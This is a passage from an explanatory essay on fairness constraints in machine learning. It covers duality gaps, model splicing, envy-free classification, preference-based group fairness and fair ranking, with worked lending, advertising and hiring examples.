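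L = error rate + λg.

The number λ is called a dual variable or multiplier. It can be positive or negative because parity forbids gaps in either direction. For any fixed λ, the lender can minimize L one person at a time, accepting people in the first group who score above 1/2 + λ and people in the second who score above 1/2 − λ.

The minimum of L for a given λ is never higher than the error rate of the best rule that satisfies parity, because that rule has g = 0, so its L equals its error rate. The dual value is the highest such minimum over all λ, and the duality gap is the constrained optimum minus the dual value. The gap is zero in this example because at λ = 0.056 the cut-offs that minimise L, 0.556 and 0.444, satisfy parity. The dual value and the constrained optimum are both 27.2 per cent.

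Like the critical ratio of Weinstein and Zeckhauser, the multiplier measures how much the objective would improve if the constraint were loosened slightly. If the lender could accept one percentage point more of the first group than of the second, its error rate would fall by about 0.05 points.

A developer can find λ by dual ascent, which starts at λ = 0 and alternates between minimizing L and adding a multiple of the remaining g to λ. If the multiple is 0.2, g falls from 0.125 to 0.069, then to 0.038 and 0.021. The method is attractive because each round is ordinary training without constraints.

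But the method can fail. Suppose that the lender has to choose one of three models:

| Model | Error rate | g | L at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.24 | −0.10 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |

Only model 3 satisfies parity, so the constrained optimum is 0.40. The dual value is 0.22, which leaves a gap of 0.18. As λ rises past 0.2, the lender switches from model 1 to model 2, and model 3 is never the best choice.

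Neural networks can have the same problem even though their parameters vary continuously. Averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't average their error rates or their values of g, so the pairs (g, error rate) that networks can reach need not form a convex set.

### Splicing two models

A lottery between models 1 and 2 would have an expected error rate of 0.22 and an expected g of 0. Barthakur and Chamon (2025), in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, use a deterministic combination instead. They call a class of models decomposable if, for any two models in the class and any measurable set Z of feature values, the class also contains the model that gives the first model's predictions inside Z and the second's outside it.

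For each set Z, we can record four numbers: how much the people in Z contribute to the error rate and to g under model 1, and how much they contribute to each under model 2. All four are measures. Some contributions to g are negative, but Lyapunov's theorem allows that. If the population has no atoms, the theorem says that for every w between 0 and 1 there is a set Z that accounts for exactly a share w of all four totals. Using model 1 inside this set and model 2 outside it gives

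error rate = 0.20w + 0.24(1 − w) and g = 0.10w − 0.10(1 − w).

With w = 1/2, the spliced model has an error rate of 0.22 and satisfies parity. The same construction, which is purification applied to models instead of labels, works for any two models and any finite number of constraints, so the set of attainable results is convex.

Convexity then closes the duality gap. Plot g horizontally and the error rate vertically, and let P be the constrained optimum, the lowest point of the set on the line g = 0. Because the set is convex, there is a straight line through (0, P) with no attainable point below it. If the line's slope is −λ, every model satisfies

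error rate + λg ≥ P.

The dual value is therefore at least P. It can't be higher than P either, so the two are equal.

This argument fails if the line is vertical. With a single equality constraint, the line cannot be vertical if some models have a positive g and others a negative one. With an inequality such as g ≤ 0.05, it cannot be vertical if at least one model has g < 0.05.

Rewriting g = 0 as the inequality g² ≤ 0 doesn't avoid the stronger condition, because no model can make g² less than 0. In the two-group example, the multiplier is about 2.6 if the lender allows g² to be as large as 0.01², and about 28 if the lender allows only 0.001². It grows without limit as the tolerance approaches zero, while the multiplier for the original equation stays at 0.056.

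Barthakur and Chamon assume that when there are several equality constraints, models can violate them by small amounts in every combination of directions. Their formulation of demographic parity breaks this assumption if the groups cover the whole population. It requires each group's acceptance rate to equal the overall rate. Because the overall rate is a weighted average of the group rates, one constraint follows from the others, and dropping it solves the problem.

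### From all functions to a trained model

The class of all measurable functions is decomposable, but the models that developers train usually aren't. Splicing two logistic regressions, for example, rarely gives another logistic regression. Barthakur and Chamon therefore prove that the gap is zero for a decomposable class and then bound what changes when a developer uses a smaller class and a finite sample. Let P now be the lowest loss that a model in the smaller class can have while satisfying the constraints, and let D be the dual value computed from the training data. With high probability,

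|P − D| ≤ (1 + Λ₀)Lν + LK·R(ν) + (1 + Λ)ζ.

The bound has three main ingredients:

- **Approximation:** ν is the distance from an optimal function in the decomposable class to some model that the developer can train.
- **Sample size:** ζ limits the difference between averages in the data and averages in the population. It shrinks as the smallest sample grows.
- **Sensitivity of the constraints:** Λ₀ is the total size of the multipliers for the decomposable class. Λ is the larger of the corresponding totals for the trainable class and for the training data. R(ν) is the furthest that parameters may have to move to satisfy the constraints exactly when they already come within Lν of doing so.

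The constants L and K limit how quickly the losses change with the predictions and how quickly the predictions change with the parameters.

If the multipliers total 0.056, they increase the effect of sampling error by less than 6 per cent, but if they total 5, they multiply it by six. A richer class of models reduces ν but usually needs more data to keep ζ small. The term with R(ν) arises because the constraints are equalities, which cannot be tightened. With inequalities, one can tighten the constraints slightly for the decomposable class, so that a nearby trainable model still satisfies the original ones.

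*Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020) developed the earlier theory for inequality constraints and convex losses. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) extended it to non-convex losses by assuming atomless distributions and decomposability. Outside fairness, *Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the same argument to prove that the duality gap is zero when developers train a generative model to forget material.

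### Experiments with the COMPAS records

Barthakur and Chamon tested demographic parity on 6,172 COMPAS records, with four racial groups and a logistic regression that predicts reoffending. They repeated the test on ten random splits of the records, with 70 per cent for training and 30 per cent for testing. They compared a model under the exact constraint with an unconstrained model and with models that allowed each group's rate to differ from the overall rate by up to a tolerance ε.

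Disparity here is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates. The exact constraint achieved the lowest disparity, about the same as a tolerance of 0.0001, and the multipliers for the two were indistinguishable. A tolerance of 0.01 led to visibly different disparities and multipliers. With the exact constraint, developers don't have to choose a tolerance, but it doesn't seem to produce fairer models than a small enough tolerance.

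A second experiment used the same target rate of positive predictions for every group. With a target of 0.5, accuracy on the test data was the same as under demographic parity, and the disparity was similar. Targets of 0.1 and 0.9 led to models that gave nearly everyone the same prediction.

These experiments don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Every feature is either categorical or sorted into a few bins, so there are only 4,320 combinations of features, each an atom that no splice can divide. Earlier bounds for small atoms suggest that splices could still come close to the results of Lyapunov's theorem if each combination were rare. Another solution is to randomize the model's decisions. Menon and Williamson show that with finitely many combinations of features, the best randomized classifier under a fairness constraint solves a linear program, and linear programs have no duality gap.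 This doesn't apply to a logistic regression with a fixed cut-off, because its decisions aren't randomized.

Another assumption is that the losses are Lipschitz, which means that a small change in a prediction can only cause a proportionally small change in the loss. Acceptance violates this because it jumps from 0 to 1 when the prediction f passes 0.5. The step that closes the gap for decomposable classes doesn't need the Lipschitz assumption, but the bound for trained models does, and training by gradient descent needs a usable slope. In the experiments, Barthakur and Chamon therefore replace the jump with a smooth curve,

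1/(1 + e^(−8(f − 0.5))).

The slope of this curve is at most 2. A steeper curve would be closer to the real decision but would make L larger and the bound weaker.

A model can satisfy the smoothed version of parity while badly violating actual parity. Suppose a model predicts 0.55 for everyone in one group. In the other group, it predicts 0.9 for 61 per cent of people and 0.1 for the rest. The smoothed acceptance rate is 0.60 in both groups, but the actual rates are 100 and 61 per cent. A model that predicts 0.775 for everyone meets a smoothed target of 0.9 but gives everyone a positive decision, which may be why the target of 0.9 led to a constant classifier. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias, 2026) points out that, in general, no theory guarantees that a model which satisfies a convex substitute for a fairness constraint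 also satisfies the original. The low disparities in the COMPAS experiments are evidence that the substitute worked on those data, at least for moderate targets.

### The right value and the wrong rule

A zero duality gap means that the dual value equals the lowest achievable loss, but minimizing the Lagrangian may still give a rule that violates the constraints. Menon and Williamson note that some minimizers may not be optimal for the original problem, and Barthakur and Chamon acknowledge that it can be hard to recover a model that satisfies the constraints and has nearly the lowest loss.

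Equalized odds in groups A and B is an extreme case. The best rule accepts 86 per cent of A's high scorers and 22 per cent of its low scorers, and its error rate is 0.30. Using A's rates minus B's, the Lagrangian with the optimal multipliers is

error rate + 0.3 × (gap in true positive rates) − 0.2 × (gap in false positive rates).

Accepting all of A's high scorers instead of none lowers the error rate by 0.2. It also adds 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225 through the first gap and subtracts 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.025 through the second, so the total doesn't change. The effects for A's low scorers cancel too. The minimum is 0.30, as it should be, but the lender reaches it by accepting everyone in group A, nobody or any selection in between. If the first multiplier is 0.29 instead of 0.3, the lender does best to accept everyone in A, and if it is 0.31, to reject them all.

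When the loss is the error rate, each group's part of the Lagrangian is a linear function of η and ρ. If the optimum lies strictly inside a group's achievable set, this function must be constant over the set, since otherwise some other point would be better. So whenever such a constraint forces a group off the boundary of its achievable set, the lender cannot use the multipliers to decide about anyone in that group.

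One remedy is to choose at random among all the models produced during dual ascent. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, consider this impractical for almost any modern application. They prove that rich enough classes of models reduce the constraint violations without randomization, which helps explain why dual methods often work in practice.

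A related difficulty is that decomposable classes are too large to learn from samples. Earlier bounds relied on a fixed smaller class, which leaves an error that more data can't remove. Rahimi and colleagues instead use a class of smooth functions that can approximate every function in a decomposable class, and they let the model become more complex as the sample grows. With enough data, their method finds the optimal value to any desired accuracy. Under further assumptions, the returned model also comes close to satisfying the constraints, up to an error that depends on the problem. This error is zero if the dual function, the minimum of the Lagrangian as a function of the multipliers, is differentiable at the optimum. The demographic parity example meets this condition, but in the equalized odds example the dual function has a kink at the optimum.

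Even a method that always found the constrained optimum wouldn't protect the people in group A, because the optimum involves cherry-picking. A developer could prevent this by allowing only group cut-offs, but the class of cut-off rules isn't decomposable, because splicing two of them doesn't generally give another. In groups A and B, the best cut-off rule that satisfies equalized odds accepts everybody, with an error rate of 0.45. The dual value is still 0.30, so banning cherry-picking creates a duality gap of 0.15. Demographic parity avoids this conflict when the loss is the error rate, because group cut-offs already minimize its Lagrangian.

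## Envy-freeness when the players are people

In every result so far, the players have been labels, and the applicants' preferences haven't mattered. Other researchers treat people as the players. They borrow envy-freeness from cake-cutting, rather than its geometry, and ask whether anyone would prefer what someone else received.

Balcan, Dick and colleagues (2019), in *Envy-Free Classification*, a paper first posted in 2018, consider a company that chooses which credit card advertisement to show each visitor to a website. Their model has a set of people, a finite set Y of outcomes and a utility u(x, y) between 0 and 1, which measures how much person x values outcome y. A classifier h gives each person a lottery over the outcomes, and u(x, h(x)) is the expected utility of that lottery. The classifier is envy-free if

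u(x, h(x)) ≥ u(x, h(x′)) for all people x and x′.

If Nora eats a slice of cake, Tom can't have it, but a company can show them both the same advertisement. This makes envy-freeness easy to achieve, because the company can show everybody the same advertisement or show each person their favourite. Either policy may be expensive, though, because the advertisement a person likes best may not be the one that earns the most. The company therefore needs the most profitable envy-free rule, and that rule must also be envy-free for visitors the company hasn't seen yet.

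### Three people and three advertisements

Suppose a company can show Ana, Ben and Cleo a travel card, a cashback card or a student card. The table gives their utilities and the company's expected revenue in cents.

| | Travel | Cashback | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's utility | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ben's utility | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Cleo's utility | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Revenue from Ana | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Revenue from Ben | 1 | 4 | 0 |
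| Revenue from Cleo | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The company would earn most by showing Ana and Cleo the student card and Ben the cashback card. But Ana values her own advertisement at 0 and Ben's at 0.5, so she envies him. There are several ways to remove the envy:

| Rule | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest revenue (not envy-free) | student | cashback | student | 12 |
| Best envy-free lottery | travel or student, half each | cashback | student | 10.5 |
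| Best envy-free rule without lotteries | cashback | cashback | student | 10 |
| Everyone's favourite | travel | cashback | student | 9 |
| Same advertisement for all | student | student | student | 8 |

The lottery helps because Ana prefers the travel card, which nobody else sees, to anything the others get. A 50% chance of seeing it is worth 0.5 to her, just enough to remove her envy, so the company can show her the profitable student card the rest of the time. Balcan and colleagues use lotteries as outcomes because, as they prove with the same idea, the best deterministic envy-free rule can be worse than the best lottery by an arbitrarily large factor.

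For a known list of people, envy-freeness is a set of linear constraints, so a linear program can find the best lotteries, as noted in the 2018 version of the paper.

### From a sample to everybody else

A rule learned from a sample can't be expected to prevent all envy among people outside it, so Balcan and colleagues relax the definition. A rule is (α, β)-envy-free if, for two people drawn at random, the probability that the first envies the second by more than β is at most α. If we draw two people independently from Ana, Ben and Cleo, the rule with the highest revenue is (1/9, 0)-envy-free, because only one of the nine ordered pairs involves envy. It is also (0, 0.5)-envy-free, because that envy is no greater than 0.5.

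One way to extend a rule beyond the sample is to treat each new visitor like the most similar person in it. Suppose two people's utilities for an outcome differ by at most L times the distance between them. If all but a share α of the population have a neighbour in the sample within distance β/(2L), the extended rule is (α, β)-envy-free, because such a visitor's utilities for their own lottery and for another person's each differ from the neighbour's by at most β/2. But the sample needed to cover the population this closely can grow exponentially with the number of features.

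Balcan and colleagues prove that no other way of extending a rule avoids this in general. Their proof divides the range of each of q features into quarters, making 4^q cells with one type of person in each. There are two outcomes, and a coin toss decides which one each type prefers. The company samples half the types and gives each its favourite, so nobody in the sample envies anyone. But these choices provide no information about the other types, so many of those get the outcome they like less. With high probability, at least one pair in 25 has envy of L/8. With ten features, this happens even though the sample contains 524,288 types.

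The theorem applies only when the company first fixes a rule for the sample and then extends it. Showing everybody the same advertisement avoids this problem, because that rule is envy-free for any population. The remedy is to choose from the start among rules simple enough to generalize.

Balcan and colleagues measure simplicity by the Natarajan dimension. A family of rules shatters a set of people if we can name two different outcomes for each person so that, whichever of the two we pick for each, some rule in the family gives everyone the outcome we picked. The Natarajan dimension is the size of the largest set the family shatters. Rules that accept everyone above a cut-off score have dimension 1, because no such rule accepts the lower scorer of two people and rejects the higher. In a common family of linear rules, each rule calculates a weighted sum of q features for each outcome and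 picks the outcome with the largest sum. This family has dimension at most q|Y|, where |Y| is the number of outcomes.

Suppose the company uses lotteries over m deterministic rules from a family of dimension d, and it samples n random pairs of people, where n is at least of order

(1/γ²) · (dm² log(dm|Y| log(m|Y|/γ)/γ) + log(1/δ)).

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every such lottery that is (α, β)-envy-free on the sampled pairs is (α + 7γ, β + 4γ)-envy-free in the population. (The theorem in the 2018 version has log(1/γ) as its last term, but the proof gives log(1/δ).) The proof replaces the infinite family with a finite list of rules that approximates it. For a list of N rules, ln(N/δ)/(2γ²) pairs are enough by a standard probability inequality.

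This requirement grows polynomially instead of exponentially, but it can still be very large. In the experiments of Balcan and colleagues, d is at most 100 and m is 5, so with γ = 0.01 the factor dm²/γ² alone reaches 25 million. Yet after training on only 100 people, their algorithm kept envy to 0.1 or less in at least 93.9 per cent of test pairs. Standard datasets don't record people's utilities, so the researchers used artificial data, constructed so that a rule of the right form had no envy and no loss. Real preferences may be harder to learn.

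### What groups prefer

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, had already applied the idea to social groups. They measure a group's benefit by the share of its members who get the good outcome, either among all members or among those with the positive label. They propose two criteria:

- Preferred treatment: each group benefits at least as much from its own classifier as it would from any other group's.
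- Preferred impact: each group benefits at least as much as it would under a given rule that equalizes benefits between groups.

Preferred impact is meant to avoid levelling down. If a lender switches from the best equalized-odds rule to accepting only the high scorers in groups A and B, A's true positive rate rises and B's stays the same, so neither group loses. Zafar and colleagues compare this to bargaining, where two parties share a gain if they agree and otherwise fall back on a default, which here is the equalized-odds rule.

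Preferred treatment can rule out the group cut-offs that are optimal under demographic parity. In the earlier example with cut-offs of 0.556 and 0.444, the lender accepts 44.4 per cent of the first group. It would accept 55.6 per cent of them if it used the second group's cut-off, so the first group has reason to envy the second. A single rule for everyone always satisfies preferred treatment, no matter how unequal its results are.

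Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, adapt these ideas to medicine, where patients want an accurate diagnosis rather than a positive one. They require each group's own classifier to serve it at least as accurately as a pooled model that ignores group membership ("rationality") and as any other group's classifier ("envy-freeness"). In their example, the same symptoms point to opposite diagnoses in two groups of 604 and 600 people. A pooled model uses the best rule for the slightly larger group and misdiagnoses 67 per cent of the smaller one. Requiring equal accuracy gives both groups an error rate of 50 per cent, while separate classifiers have error rates of about 33 per cent.

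Separate classifiers need enough data from each group. Ustun and colleagues prove that the required sample grows with the inverse square of a group's measured advantage from its own classifier, so if the advantage halves, the group needs four times as many patients. This difficulty also arises in practice. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) found that simple separate classifiers failed to beat the pooled model on HAM10000, a collection of skin images, whether patients were split by sex or by age, so the safe choice was to give everybody the pooled model. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) removes the need for demographic records by having the algorithm form the groups itself. Each of these groups prefers its own classifier, but the groups may not match the social groups that a regulator wants to protect.

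In *Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions*, Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah (2020) found a loophole in the earlier definitions. Suppose a lender's rule for group A rejects everybody, and its rule for group B accepts everybody except applicants whose features reveal membership of A. Group A would gain nothing by switching to B's rule, so the lender satisfies preferred treatment while lending only to B.

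Hossain and colleagues therefore compare outcomes instead of classifiers. Their group envy-freeness requires the members of a group to value their own outcomes, on average, at least as highly as the outcomes another group's members receive. Group A values its own outcomes at 0 and B's at 1, so the lender fails this test. It passes the envy-freeness test of Ustun and colleagues, since both rules are correct for 40 per cent of group A. But it fails their rationality test if the pooled model accepts only high scorers, because that model is correct for 80 per cent of A.

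An auditor can check group envy-freeness from outcomes and utilities, without access to the lender's rules. The criterion also generalizes well. For linear rules, the sample needed grows only logarithmically with the number of pairs of groups to protect.

If everyone values acceptance at 1 and rejection at 0, group envy-freeness in both directions is equivalent to demographic parity. Applying it only to people with the positive label gives equal opportunity, and applying it separately to people with each label gives equalized odds. When preferences are more varied, a developer can't repair an unfair model just by adjusting its predictions, the way Hardt and colleagues did. Hossain and colleagues prove that a rule chosen without knowledge of people's utilities can guarantee that one group won't envy another only if it gives every member of the first group the second group's average lottery.

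### Preferences and qualifications

*Preference-Informed Fairness* (Kim, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a university assigning students to job interviews to illustrate that individual fairness ignores preferences and envy-freeness ignores qualifications. Three equally qualified students each prefer a different employer. Individual fairness requires similar lotteries for similar people, so the university can't give each student their first choice. Envy-freeness allows that, but if a fourth student with much lower grades wants the same interview as the first and gets no interview, that student envies the first, and the assignment is no longer envy-free.

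Their solution, preference-informed individual fairness, lets a rule π depart from individual fairness when the affected person prefers the result. For every two people i and j, there must be some lottery p such that

D(p, π(j)) ≤ d(i, j) and i likes π(i) at least as much as p.

Here d(i, j) measures how different i and j are for the task, and D is the total variation distance between two lotteries. Person i could have received the lottery p without violating individual fairness with respect to j. Any individually fair rule meets the condition, because we can choose p = π(i), and so does any envy-free rule, because we can choose p = π(j).

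Suppose Ben and Cleo are equally qualified for the credit cards and Ana differs from both by the same distance. The company's highest possible revenue is then as follows:

| Requirement | Distance 0 | Distance 0.2 | Distance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual fairness | 8 | 8.2 | 9 |
| Envy-freeness | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Preference-informed fairness | 10.5 | 10.8 | 12 |

Ben is certain to see the cashback advertisement, so at a distance of 0.2, p can give an 80 per cent chance of that advertisement and a 20 per cent chance of the student card. Ana values this lottery at 0.4, so she needs only a 40 per cent chance of seeing the travel card. At a distance of 1, the company has no obligation to her and can use its most profitable rule.

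None of these criteria guarantees that people do well. In another example from Kim and colleagues, everybody wants outcome p and values q and r at zero. The decision-maker earns most by giving q to half the people and r to the rest. If everybody is equally qualified, individual fairness rules out this split, and the best remaining choice is to give everybody p. Envy-freeness and preference-informed fairness both allow the split, because nobody envies anybody when all the assigned outcomes are worthless to them. Kim and colleagues suggest adding a minimum level of welfare as a separate constraint.

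### Ranking job candidates

Goods are scarce again when a program ranks people, because only one candidate can be at the top of an employer's list. *Fair Ranking as Fair Division* (Saito and Joachims, 2022) treats positions in a ranking as the cake and the ranked items, such as job candidates, as the players. A candidate's impact is the expected number of relevant employers who see them. Choosing among rankings at random makes the positions divisible.

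Their example has two employers and two candidates, here called Ida and Omar, and employers look only at the top position. Ida's relevance is 0.8 for the first employer and 0.5 for the second, and Omar's is 0.3 and 0.4. The last row of the table comes from the method described below.

| Policy | Ida's impact | Omar's impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Exposure in proportion to relevance | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.23 |
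| Random order | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Highest Nash welfare | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

Earlier fairness methods often made exposure proportional to relevance. In this example, that rule always puts Ida first for the first employer and puts her first for the second employer 30 per cent of the time. Omar does worse than under a random order, and he envies Ida, whose positions would be worth 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.42 to him. Saito and Joachims add that a platform could give men and women equal exposure while showing men for high-paying jobs and women for low-paying ones.

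They instead maximize Nash welfare, the product of the candidates' impacts. In this example, that puts Ida first for the first employer and Omar first for the second. Neither candidate envies the other, and both do better than under a random order.

When only the top position counts, a standard argument from fair division shows why this works. At the maximum, moving a small part of candidate j's exposure to candidate i can't increase the product. If that part is worth vᵢ to i and vⱼ to j, then

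vᵢ/Impᵢ ≤ vⱼ/Impⱼ,

where Imp is a candidate's total impact. Adding this up over everything j has shows that j's whole share is worth at most Impᵢ to i, so i doesn't envy j. Adding up over all n candidates shows that i gets at least 1/n of the value of all the top positions, which is what a random order would provide. The result is also Pareto-optimal, because any improvement would raise the product.

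If lower positions count too, each candidate must occupy exactly one position on every list. The platform can't give j's position to i without moving j to another, so the simple argument no longer applies. Saito and Joachims prove that the solution is still Pareto-optimal, but it is only approximately envy-free.

### Unknown, adapted and identical preferences

All these methods require information about what people want. Balcan and colleagues argue that utilities are easier to learn than the similarity measure that individual fairness requires, and that an advertiser can use click rates as a proxy for them. Kim and colleagues add that decision-makers often have an interest in learning preferences accurately, but warn that estimates may be worse for minorities.

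That interest isn't always there. Suppose the company underestimates Ana's utility for the cashback card as 0.3 instead of 0.5. It then shows her the travel card only 30 per cent of the time and earns 0.6 cents more, while she still envies Ben. Ana could also get a better lottery by exaggerating how much she likes Ben's advertisement. Truthfulness therefore matters again, although it was irrelevant when the players were labels.

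*Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) shows that fairness rules in lending can hurt the group they are meant to help if the regulator is wrong about people's utilities. Suppose a lender achieves equal opportunity by accepting some of group B's low scorers, who each have a 0.3 probability of repaying. If a borrower gains 1 from a loan they repay and loses 1 from a default, each of these extra borrowers loses 0.4 on average. Estimating preferences calls for caution, but a rule that ignores them still assumes that everybody wants a loan, which is sometimes wrong.

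A harder objection is that injustice can shape preferences. If women have learned that engineering firms won't hire them, they may stop clicking on engineering jobs. A platform that learns from clicks will then show them fewer of these jobs, and the result may be envy-free. Better estimates wouldn't help, because the platform has measured the preferences correctly. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the available outcomes may be biased and that fairness may sometimes require going against people's preferences, a case they leave outside their framework. Zafar and colleagues also accept that parity is sometimes the right goal. In this example, a regulator could require the platform to show engineering jobs equally often to equally qualified men and women, whatever they click on.

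Finally, preferences provide little guidance when everyone wants the same thing. Balcan and colleagues say that envy-freeness doesn't suit decisions about loans or bail, because it would give everybody the same chance of the good outcome. If groups A and B were the same size, a lender following this rule could be right at most 55 per cent of the time, by accepting everybody. It would be right 75 per cent of the time if it accepted only the high scorers.

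The weaker criteria avoid this result, but they reduce to familiar criteria. Group envy-freeness becomes demographic parity or one of its variants. Preference-informed fairness becomes ordinary individual fairness, because nobody prefers a smaller chance of a loan, so no departure from individual fairness is acceptable to the person it affects. The lender still has to decide which differences between applicants justify different treatment, and can't do so from the applicants' preferences.
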